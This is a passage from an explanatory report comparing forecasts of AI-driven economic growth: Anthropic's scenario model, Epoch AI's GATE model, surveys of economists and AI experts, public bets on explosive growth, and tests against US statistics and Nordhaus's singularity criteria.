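| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other pay, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly the whole gain goes to owners of capital. Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. If wages adjusted immediately, cognitive pay would end up 42 percent below the path without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages hardly moved, pay would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent would be unemployed. The effect on GDP varies much less, from 37 percent above the path without AI if wages adjust immediately to 29 percent if they hardly move. A rough labour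 market model is therefore good enough for projecting growth, but not for planning unemployment insurance.

### Converting the scenarios to yearly effects

Converting the GDP gains into yearly effects requires deciding when they began. The model's base year is 2024, but the three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026, when the effect on GDP was still small. The results are for the start of 2030, so the best period to use is three and a half years, and four is a reasonable round number.

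| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Points a year over 3.5 years | 0.5 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| Points a year over 4 years | 0.4 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Points a year over 6 years | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Extra growth in the final year | 0.4 | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| Points a year over 25 years, if the gain stops in 2030 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The MIT Stone Center lists the extreme scenario as adding 2.1 points a year, a quarter of the 8.4 in the table. Its figure is correct, but it measures total factor productivity rather than GDP and spreads the gain over six years. Korinek and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, so their published growth rate of 15.4 percent equals 16.6 percent as an ordinary yearly increase.

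Up to 2030, AI's effect in the modest scenario is larger than the likely climate effect of 0.1 to 0.3 points and about the same as ageing's, but less than half the high climate estimate. In the substantial scenario, AI's effect exceeds the largest central estimate for climate change, 1.3 points, and in the extreme scenario it is about six times that estimate.

But those climate estimates are averages over 25 years or more. If AI's gain stopped in 2030 and growth went back to 2 percent, the modest scenario would add only 0.06 percentage points to average annual growth over 25 years, which is less than climate change is likely to subtract. The substantial scenario would roughly match the top of the likely climate range, and even the extreme one would fall slightly short of the highest climate estimate. So a few years of fast growth don't determine which force matters more over a generation,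 unless the growth continues.

Each of these effects is conditional on its scenario. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and being in the middle doesn't make "substantial" their best guess.

### What the public's answers imply

To see which scenario people expect, Korinek and colleagues had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would be able to do eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also predicted how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. Fifty-two percent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business with no employees. Thirty-nine percent expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, while 40 percent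 said that would never happen.

The model turned each person's survey answers into a GDP forecast. In the median forecast, GDP was 8.6 percent above the path without AI, very close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 3 to 19 percent. The survey didn't ask anyone to predict GDP. Only 3,259 people answered every question needed for the calculation, and the model used the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey didn't cover.

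The result also depends heavily on how respondents were asked about AI's abilities. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks, which translates to 71 percent of cognitive work in the model. But when people in cognitive jobs were asked about their own working hours, the median answer was only 27 percent. Using 27 percent would put AI's reach at about 17 percent of all work, lower than in the modest scenario, and would cut the productivity gain by more than half. People may underestimate how exposed their own jobs are, or the eight tasks may leave out most of what they do. Either way, the survey is weak evidence that the public expects 5 percent growth.

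### What the model leaves out

Demand is the largest omission that makes the model too optimistic. The model calculates what the economy could produce, but not whether anyone would buy it. In the extreme scenario, nearly 12 percent of workers are unemployed, and their lower spending could cause further layoffs. In the near term, however, omitting demand makes the model too pessimistic, because it leaves out the extra spending on building data centres. Several economists who reviewed a draft raised this point, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that presents the scenarios.

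The model also has no robots, so AI can't affect physical work. This makes its estimates too low if robots improve quickly, though probably not by much before 2030, because factories take a long time to build. Korinek and colleagues give this as their main reason for stopping at 2030. They also leave out further improvement in the machines that already did part of the work before 2024, which again makes the growth estimates too low.

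Projections that leave out catastrophes overstate expected GDP. Even a 1 percent chance of a disaster that halved GDP by 2030 would cancel almost a third of the gain in the modest scenario.

The model's weak feedback from research tends instead to make its projections too low. In the model, AI speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer, which increases research budgets. Even in the extreme scenario, this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought it too low. The omission matters less than it seems to, because a person who expects AI to improve itself can enter a larger productivity gain directly. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require such self-improvement. Adding a strong research loop without lowering the productivity gain entered would therefore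 count some progress twice.

Korinek and Jones, who both worked on the paper, are known for work that points in opposite directions. Korinek helped write the study of when automated AI research makes growth explode, while Jones and Tonetti stress that weak links slow growth. The joint model tempers both ideas, making tasks somewhat easier to substitute than Jones and Tonetti assume and the research loop too weak to produce a singularity. Their agreement on a framework is a point in its favour, but it covers how to calculate the result, not which inputs are right.

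Anthropic, the publisher, also has an interest in the answer. It sells AI, employs Jones, and gains if customers and investors expect large effects, though a forecast of 12 percent unemployment does little to promote its products. Data on Claude's users also helped set the model's starting point and its range for how often AI replaces workers. Acemoglu and Moll were among the outside economists who commented on the draft, although Anthropic didn't ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated the effects already visible in the data. The best safeguard is that every input is public, so sceptics can change the inputs and rerun the model.

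### Letting the economy pay for its own AI

Anthropic's model takes AI's progress as an input, while the research group Epoch AI tries to calculate it. *GATE* (2025) describes Epoch's model, which borrows the integrated assessment approach from climate economics. Climate models of this type link the economy and the atmosphere in a loop in which production causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming damages production. In GATE, production pays for computing power and AI research, which let AI automate more tasks. This automation raises production, which pays for more computing.

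In the model, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much computing power it takes to automate each task, and so invests heavily. Epoch AI reports that the planner's best investment in AI for 2025 was 25 trillion dollars, about a quarter of world output. The model then predicts world growth of 23 percent in 2027.

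Epoch AI itself considers that growth figure extremely unlikely, and the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* asks whether the model's creators are "hallucinating". Epoch AI therefore offers three additions that slow growth in the model: AI companies capture only part of the benefit from their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers don't move to other tasks. With all three included, projected world growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

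The investment figure is a more serious problem, because actual spending on AI in 2025 was nowhere near 25 trillion dollars. Epoch AI suggests that the world may be investing too little, but concedes that investors may see something the model leaves out. The second explanation seems at least as plausible. GATE assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task, and it doesn't separately account for the robots that physical work would need. Including uncertainty about investment returns lowers the planner's spending to about 15 percent of world output, still far more than actual spending.

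GATE also leaves out AI's contribution to research in fields other than AI, which could make growth even faster than the model projects. *GATE* notes that the model produces no prices, wages or interest rates, so it is harder to check against real data than an ordinary economic model. The model is useful for studying how investment and automation reinforce each other, but its dates and growth rates are a poor basis for a forecast.

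In Anthropic's substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of work by 2030 but growth is only 5.4 percent, while in GATE the same reach can push growth above 20 percent. Weak links explain little of this difference, since the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6 in GATE and 0.5 in Anthropic's model. Adoption explains much more, because firms in GATE don't need time to learn to use what AI can do, whereas firms in the substantial scenario use it for only 40 percent of the work it could affect. If they used it for all of that work, GDP would be more than 20 percent above the path without AI, instead of 8 percent, according to the simplified equations that Korinek and colleagues provide.

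## What experts forecast and what bettors stake

The results of growth models depend on their inputs, and well-informed people choose very different ones. Surveys record what these people expect, and a few of them have also bet money on their forecasts.

### A survey that separates ability from output

A growth forecast combines a guess about how good AI will get with a guess about what that will do to the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about each separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours to answer on average.

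Participants read three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030. With slow progress, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it handles almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Participants estimated the probability of each scenario, then forecast US GDP growth overall and under each one.

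On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and slow progress 39 percent. The table shows each group's median forecasts of yearly growth.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI | 80% range, 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
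| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists evidently see only a weak link between AI's abilities and economic output. If machines can do most work better than people by 2030, the economists expect growth in the late 2040s to be one percentage point higher than in their overall forecast. Such growth would still be high by recent standards. The United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5 percent in 1992–2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study.

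By a rough calculation, the economists' growth forecast depends little on the pace of AI progress. They forecast growth of 2.5 percent overall and 3.5 percent with rapid progress, which implies about 2.3 percent otherwise. An economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise the overall forecast to 3.5 percent. One who kept the probability of rapid progress at 14 percent, but thought it would bring growth of 15 percent, would raise the forecast to 4.1 percent. Karger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a statistical breakdown of the experts' long-run forecasts. The experts in this survey disagreed more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable it will become, whereas Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about AI's future capability.

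The one-point gap understates AI's yearly effect, because the overall forecast of 2.5 percent already includes some growth from AI. Government and private forecasters typically expect long-run growth of 1.7 percent. If that were the growth rate without AI, rapid AI progress would add 1.8 points a year, more than even the high estimates for climate change subtract. The overall forecast would then include a gain of 0.8 points from AI, although the economists may have had other reasons for being more optimistic than those forecasters.

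### Why better AI might not mean much more growth

In written explanations summarised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the economists gave many of the same arguments about weak links and construction delays. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and they expected ageing, trade wars and lower immigration to offset part of the gain from AI. Some also mentioned war, social collapse or an AI catastrophe, which may help explain why their range goes down to 1 percent.

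Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth before 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s. By then, firms would have had almost 20 years to adopt machines that could already do most work in 2030. Yet the economists' growth forecast for the rapid case rises only from 3.3 to 3.5 percent. The economists must either expect some bottlenecks to last for decades or think that most of the boom would be over by 2045.

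The survey can't distinguish between these, because it covered growth only in 2025–29 and 2045–49. If growth reached 15 percent in 2033 and fell back to 3 percent by 2044, both forecasts could be right even though the economy had boomed in between. The institute calculates that growth of 3.5 percent instead of 2.5 would make GDP 25 percent larger in 2050, but that assumes the same gap in every year.

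Some of the AI experts forecast explosive growth, at rates well above 10 percent, but their forecasts hardly affect the medians. Karger and colleagues also cut off everything above 10 percent when they pooled the forecasts to show the spread of opinion. The survey is therefore good evidence about what a typical expert expects but poor evidence about the chance of 30 percent growth.

It is also unclear how typical the participants were. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the team contacted (3 percent) completed the survey. The final sample included just two economists from the "well-known" group, which covered Nobel laureates and similar figures. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for experience and region made little difference.

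The survey's age is probably a bigger problem for the 14 percent chance the economists gave rapid AI progress than for their growth forecasts. The survey closed in February 2026, before AI began doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. But even if the economists now gave rapid progress a 50 percent chance, their overall growth forecast would be only 2.9 percent, unless they also changed their views on the economy.

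A later survey by the institute suggests that few people have changed their minds about the near future. Pethokoukis (2026) reports in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* that in spring 2026, about 80 percent of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public thought the world would look much the same at the end of 2030. But the question wasn't about GDP, and most streets and offices might look much the same even if growth doubled. After four years of 5 percent growth, the economy would be 10 percent larger than after four years at 2.5 percent.

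Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) covers a poll of macroeconomists published in December. The economists expected growth to continue, and their most common answer for when the next recession would start was 2029 or later. They considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause.

### What people at AI companies expect

The best-known growth forecasts from people in or close to the industry are far outside the economists' range: Amodei's 10 to 15 percent a year, Aschenbrenner's 30 percent or more, and Douglas's "economic doublings". Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has discussed an amount instead of a rate. He called a U.S. GDP of $44 trillion by 2030 outlandish but argued that it could happen under "singularity-like conditions", according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

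US GDP was roughly 32 trillion dollars in 2026. Reaching 44 trillion would take growth of 7 to 10 percent a year, depending on whether Clark meant the end or the beginning of 2030. If his figure included inflation, real growth would be a couple of percentage points lower.

A handful of quotations may not represent the people who work at AI companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 Anthropic employees with the 10,980 US adults from the company's August survey. Ninety-one percent of the staff and 39 percent of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

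*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, gives the growth rates that Anthropic's model calculated for people who had answered enough of the questions. The median for 2030 was 17.1 percent for Anthropic's staff and 5.4 percent for the adults. Nobody in either group had forecast 17.1 percent, and the company says the staff's answers aren't its official outlook.

The AI experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues, half of whom worked at AI companies, forecast growth of only 2.5 percent for 2025–29. Even with rapid AI progress, they expected 5.3 percent in the late 2040s. Working on AI doesn't necessarily lead people to expect double-digit growth. These results may differ from those for Anthropic's staff because the experts forecast GDP directly, while a model produced the GDP forecast for the staff. Anthropic's staff also answered more than five months later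 and all work for one company.

### Incentives, knowledge of AI and knowledge of growth

Incentives may influence these forecasts. AI companies have a reason to predict a boom, because they need investors and investors like to hear about enormous markets. People who expect a boom are also presumably more likely to join an AI company. Economists have a reason to stay close to the consensus, because a wrong forecast does little harm to their reputation if most others made it too. The surveys can't show how much any of this matters. Karger and colleagues paid their experts by the hour and offered prizes for the best explanations, so nobody earned more by being accurate.

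Knowledge of AI explains less of the difference between forecasts than one might expect. The economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61 percent, and the AI experts put it at 62 percent. Anthropic's staff expected much faster progress than the public did, although the Korean summary reports that the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. Their beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap in expected growth. Of US adults who use AI at work, 26 percent said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of the staff.

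The staff may well be right about their own work. They use the newest models every day, and much of what an AI company does is programming and research, where AI has improved fastest. But their experience doesn't apply to the whole economy, because a nurse or an electrician can't expect the same gains.

Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. This might support Cunningham's view that people mostly disagree about AI rather than economics, but the growth figures can't test that view properly. The same model converted everyone's answers into GDP, so the figures couldn't reflect a respondent's disagreement with the model itself. Karger and colleagues let each expert decide how AI would affect growth, so their result is better evidence.

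Knowledge of growth seems to explain much of the difference between economists and the industry's most famous forecasters. Several economists noted that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth, which is a strong argument against expecting it by default. It is weaker evidence about a world in which machines can do most work, since no economist has data from one. The economists' wide range of 1 to 7 percent suggests that they know this.

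### Writing a forecast that can be scored

The Kent Clark Center asked prominent economists whether AI would cause a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person over the next ten years. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago expected substantial gains but thought the statistics might understate them at first. Acemoglu saw "huge uncertainty". The question is useful for collecting opinions, but nobody will be able to score the answers for accuracy, because "substantial" could mean an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to one economist and an extra 3 to another.

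A forecast that can be scored needs a measure, a threshold, a deadline and a probability. It also needs rules for awkward cases, and those rules are easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will benefit. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet that Moll and others made on the social network X in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill staked 10,000 dollars on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked 25,000 each. Moll staked 40,000 dollars against fast growth, and Andrew Ho staked 200,000.

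The fast-growth side wins if US GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak by the end of 2033. Most of the bet's terms deal with ways this condition could fail to work as intended.

| Term | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| The official series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) decides | Each side choosing its own statistics |
| Growth counts from the highest quarter at least a year earlier | A win for recovering from a slump |
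| Any quarter can qualify | A boom split between two calendar years |
| Only human beings count as population | AI systems lowering GDP per person |
| Between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the BEA's third estimate decides | Payment on an early figure that soon changes |
| Later revisions don't reopen the bet | A dispute that never ends |
| A neutral person rules if the series ends or the result is unclear | A bet with no answer |
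| The stakes rise with consumer prices | Inflation shrinking the payment |

The rule about the previous peak is strict, since after a 10 percent slump GDP per person would have to grow 28 percent from its low point to qualify. The population rule matters because GDP per person would halve on paper if statisticians ever counted AI systems as part of the population and there were as many of them as people.

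The bet's terms have at least one loophole. If a pandemic killed 20 percent of the population and output fell by only 5 percent, GDP per person would rise by 19 percent, so the fast-growth side could win because of a catastrophe. Requiring total GDP to rise by 15 percent as well would have closed the loophole.

### What four-to-one odds reveal

For every dollar the fast-growth side stakes, the other side stakes four. If p is the probability of fast growth, a dollar on it has an expected profit of

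4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

This is zero when p is 20 percent. Someone who cares only about the money should bet on fast growth if they think its probability is above 20 percent, and against it if they think the probability is lower.

The bet therefore implies only that Moll puts the chance below 20 percent and MacAskill puts it above. Moll would accept the bet whether he put the chance at 19 percent and expected to gain about 500 dollars, or put it at 1 percent and expected to gain 9,500 dollars. His real figure is probably well below 20 percent, since he and Imas call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely. MacAskill's could be anywhere from just over 20 percent to near certainty.

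That range is too wide to settle how AI compares with climate change. Suppose growth in GDP per person jumps from 2 to 15 percent for one year and then returns to normal. A 20 percent chance of this adds about 0.35 percentage points a year to expected growth, averaged over the roughly seven and a half years until the end of 2033, while a 1 percent chance adds less than 0.02. AI's expected effect would match the likely climate effect of 0.1 to 0.3 points if the jump had a probability of roughly 6 to 17 percent. Those probabilities are all below the limit, so they are consistent with Moll's side of the bet.

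To learn what people believe, one has to ask them for a probability or offer them bets at different odds. If someone would bet on fast growth at two to one but not at even money, their probability is between 33 and 50 percent. One can also score a stated probability. One common method squares the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no boom comes by 2033, a forecast of 20 percent gets 0.04 and a forecast of 1 percent gets 0.0001. If one does come, the scores are 0.64 and about 0.98.

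One result is weak evidence of who has the better judgment, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Forecasters who expect 15 percent economic growth by 2033 should also give probabilities for, say, 4 percent by 2028 and 7 percent by 2030. People could then start comparing forecasters' records years before 2033.

### Money in a very rich or ruined world

The 20 percent limit also assumes that a dollar is worth as much to the winner in a boom as it would be otherwise. Usually, extra money matters less to people who are already rich. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If a boom would make the bettors k times as rich as they would be without it, the limit at four-to-one odds becomes

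p = k ÷ (k + 4)

If the boom made them only 15 percent richer, the limit would be 22 percent, so one year of fast growth barely raises it. The limit would be 33 percent if the boom made them twice as rich, and 71 percent if it made them ten times as rich. The same limit applies to the sceptics, because they would lose the bet only if the boom happened, and the loss would hurt less if they were richer too. Someone who thought a tenfold boom more likely than not could therefore sensibly refuse to bet on it at four to one.

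GDP per person is only a rough guide to a bettor's income. Someone who owns shares in AI companies might become far richer than average, and someone who lost an office job to AI might need the winnings badly. MacAskill's side of the bet partly avoids this problem because, if he wins, Moll will give the money to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. Such a charity might find the money especially useful during a boom.

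Disaster is harder to bet on because nobody can collect after human extinction, and money might be worthless after a government or banking system collapses. If half of all fast-growth outcomes ended before the winners could spend their winnings, the limit would again be 33 percent. Putting the stakes in a locked account wouldn't help, and the August bet relies only on the bettors' reputations. A bet would work better for people who expect a catastrophe if the sceptic paid them at the start and got the money back with interest if the world was still intact at the deadline.

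### Other bets on a boom or a collapse

The researcher Matthew Barnett has made two bets on 30 percent growth, one with Ted Sanders and one with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan gives the terms of both in *Explosive Growth Bet*. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he describes a third bet, which also pays if the economy collapses.

| Who expects a large change | Who doubts it | Condition | Deadline | Odds | Limit |
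|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie, Cohen | Moll, Ho | US GDP per person 15% above its previous peak | End of 2033 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| Barnett | Sanders | World GDP or energy use 30% above its previous peak | Start of 2043 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| Barnett | Caplan | World GDP 30% above its previous peak | Start of 2043 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| Karnofsky | Caplan | World GDP at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | 5 to 1 | 17% |

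Barnett's bets deal with the falling value of money by setting the stakes in shares. At the end, the loser will owe the current value of a stake in the S&P 500 share index as of July 2023, which is 2,000 dollars' worth if Caplan loses and 500 dollars' worth if Barnett does. If shares rose tenfold in a boom and only doubled without one, Caplan would pay 20,000 dollars or receive 1,000, a ratio of twenty to one. But if the bettors' own wealth rises in step with shares, the payments matter as much to them as 2,000 and 500 dollars do today, and the limit stays at 20 percent.

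Caplan doubts that AI can overcome obstacles such as building permits, and asks how world output could "more than double in a year". His point about permits still applies, but the bet requires growth of only 30 percent.

Karnofsky is betting on a large change in world GDP, in either direction. He wins 5,000 dollars if it quadruples or halves, and otherwise pays 1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years takes average growth of 7.2 percent a year, so he could win without any year of explosive growth. At Moll and Imas's 4 to 5 percent, the economy would only a little more than double, and he would lose.

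The bet's terms don't require AI to be the cause, so a win for Karnofsky wouldn't by itself show that he was right about AI. He would also win if a nuclear war halved world output. Experts' 2022 estimates of the yearly probability of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity imply a chance of about 2 percent over 20 years. He would win nothing if humanity went extinct, because the bet is void if either man dies.

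Caplan judges his own bet, which would normally be a serious flaw, but two of the terms favour Karnofsky. Caplan only has to find it "plausible" that the threshold was met, and he has promised to count production that official figures miss, such as AI systems building things in space for their own purposes. The August 2026 bet would ignore that production because it counts only what the BEA publishes.

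## How to test the forecasts against statistics and market prices

Official statistics and bond prices already provide some evidence on whether growth will be fast, years before the bets on it settle. US statistics show a boom in building data centres and at most a small effect on productivity. Long-term interest rates are far below the level that standard theory would predict if investors were sure of double-digit growth, although rates might stay low during an economic boom for several reasons.

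### What US statistics show now

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence, mostly in June 2026. Investment in data centres and their chips had risen sharply, and demand for inputs such as memory chips had raised prices enough to push up overall inflation. They found small, mixed effects on jobs, with some effect on people early in their careers. AI's effect on productivity also appeared small.

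Productivity growth has risen. The blog post *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026) cites a San Francisco Fed report that the US economy grew about 2.5 percent a year over the past three years, while employment growth slowed to near zero. When the number of workers barely changes, nearly all growth in output is growth in output per worker. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. A rough calculation from Korinek and colleagues' figures supports this view, implying that AI had raised total factor productivity by only about 0.3 percent by mid-2026, or 0.1 percentage points a year over three years.

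Adoption figures look more dramatic, but they depend on what the survey counts. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, while 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. The firm survey counts a small shop and a huge bank equally, though large firms use AI more. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in which adoption was widespread but shallow, and measured productivity gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived.

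GDP growth is also ordinary. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that GDP in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.2 percent higher than a year earlier. Econbrowser reports that the government revised its figure for the third quarter of 2026 upwards, but one quarter's revision is weak evidence of a lasting change.

### Construction spending and lasting gains

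Building data centres raises GDP even if the AI inside them never makes anyone more productive. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from 155 billion dollars in 2022 to 381 billion in 2025, and they expect 755 billion in 2026 and 1,090 billion in 2027. These totals are worldwide and include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

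Growth depends on the change in spending, not its level. Suppose all of this spending took place in the United States and 70 percent of it went on imports. The increase of 374 billion dollars in 2026 would equal 1.2 percent of GDP, but only the domestic part, about 0.36 percent of GDP, would add to growth. If spending stayed at 755 billion in 2027, it would add nothing to that year's growth, and if it fell back to 381 billion, it would subtract about as much as it had added in 2026. But a productivity gain of 0.36 percent would keep GDP higher after construction stopped.

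The easiest mistake in measuring AI investment's contribution to GDP growth is to forget imports. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) combines spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade. From 2025 to early 2026, these items contributed meaningfully to growth, but their net contribution varied a lot because computer imports cancelled much of it in some quarters. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for a fifth of growth in the year to the end of 2025, or about 0.4 percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with Furman's estimate that data centre construction has raised GDP by 0.3 percent in total, unless the higher figure does not subtract all the imports.

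The construction boom may well continue. Econbrowser reports that the largest data centre companies plan to spend 500 billion dollars more than in 2026. But it questions whether lenders and investors will keep funding these plans, since about 700 billion dollars of corporate commitments involve one chip maker, Nvidia.

### Which figures would move first

Soto and colleagues expect AI to follow the sequence of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. The technology improves and gets cheaper, then firms invest in and adopt it, and productivity and employment change across the economy only after that.

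| Stage | Figures to watch | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability and cost | Length of software tasks AI can complete, price of chips | Improving fast |
| Investment and adoption | Data centre construction, computer purchases, share of firms using AI | Rising fast, but use is shallow |
| Exposed industries | Productivity in information, finance and professional services | No clear break from earlier trends |
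| Whole economy | Productivity, GDP, unemployment | Small effects at most |

Investment has already moved, but it would also have moved in a bubble, so the most useful early sign would be a widening gap in productivity growth between the industries most exposed to AI and those least exposed, such as construction and transport. Productivity seems to have grown faster in the exposed industries before AI too, so a gap by itself isn't evidence.

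Industry data can also reveal an effect that is hard to see in the national figure. Suppose the industries exposed to AI produce a third of output, and their productivity growth rises by 2 percentage points while nothing else changes. National productivity growth then rises by about 0.7 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for normal year-to-year variation.

Hiring may change before layoffs do. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects young workers mainly through slower hiring. Productivity gains come late in their sequence of effects, so the weak productivity figures so far don't refute forecasts for the 2030s. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*) that it would become clear over the next year or two how quickly AI is improving and spreading. However, the GDP paths in Anthropic's scenarios diverge mostly after 2027.

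### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), by the climate economist William Nordhaus, proposes tests for whether economic growth is about to accelerate sharply. It starts from the cost of computing, which fell by about 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. Whether this eventually makes the whole economy grow explosively depends on how easily computers can substitute for everything else, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

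He simulates an economy with a fixed number of workers and machines that improve 10 percent a year. With an elasticity of substitution between workers and machines of 1.25, growth accelerates and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Growth passes 20 percent a year, his threshold for a singularity, at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. He then looks for signs of the same process in US data.

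| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Close to 1 | Unclear |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising towards 80% | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Ratio of capital to output falling slowly | Negative |
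| Computers, software and similar assets becoming most of all capital | Share rising slowly | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Fast productivity growth outside the computer industry | No broad rise | Negative |

The last test checks whether statisticians are missing a boom. If they undercounted the improvement in the computers that other industries buy, those industries would seem to produce more from the same inputs, so their measured productivity would jump.

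Nordhaus also tests whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on goods that get cheaper quickly. In data on 89 categories of spending since 1929, they tend to spend a slightly smaller share on such goods, which has lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. According to the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, the 2021 version of his article includes two further signs, rapidly falling prices for capital goods and accelerating wages, neither of which had appeared.

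Productivity growth has picked up since then, although the Federal Reserve economists mostly don't credit AI. Axios reports that workers' share of income fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which leaves 47 percent for capital and other income. At Nordhaus's trend of 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would still not reach 80 percent until about 2096.

The AI boom has also added little to the capital stock so far. With the spending figures and 25 percent yearly depreciation that Wachter and Wachter use, the five companies' equipment would be worth about 2.2 trillion dollars at the end of 2027, or roughly 3 percent of private capital. However, AI equipment is only one part of what Nordhaus counts as information capital.

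These dates rely on extending trends in a straight line, but the trends would change if growth took off. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, labour's share falls 15 points in about three and a half years, nine times as fast as in Nordhaus's trend. Growth passes 15 percent a year while capital's share is only 55 percent, so an economy can come close to his growth threshold long before it reaches his capital threshold. The elasticity test isn't decisive either, because growth in Jones and Tonetti's model can explode at an elasticity below 1 if machines keep taking over new tasks.

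A commenter in the forum discussion objects that Nordhaus uses fairly short-term data and a very specific model of technological change. The objection seems fair. His tests are good evidence that a takeoff had not begun by the mid-2010s, but weak evidence about whether one could begin in the 2030s.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Unlike statistics, which describe the past, bond prices depend on what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) would be very high if investors expected transformative AI soon.

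Consider someone deciding whether to spend a dollar now or lend it for a year. They are impatient, so they value a dollar next year 1 percent less than a dollar today. They also expect to be richer next year. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, as in the example of the bets, lending is worthwhile only when

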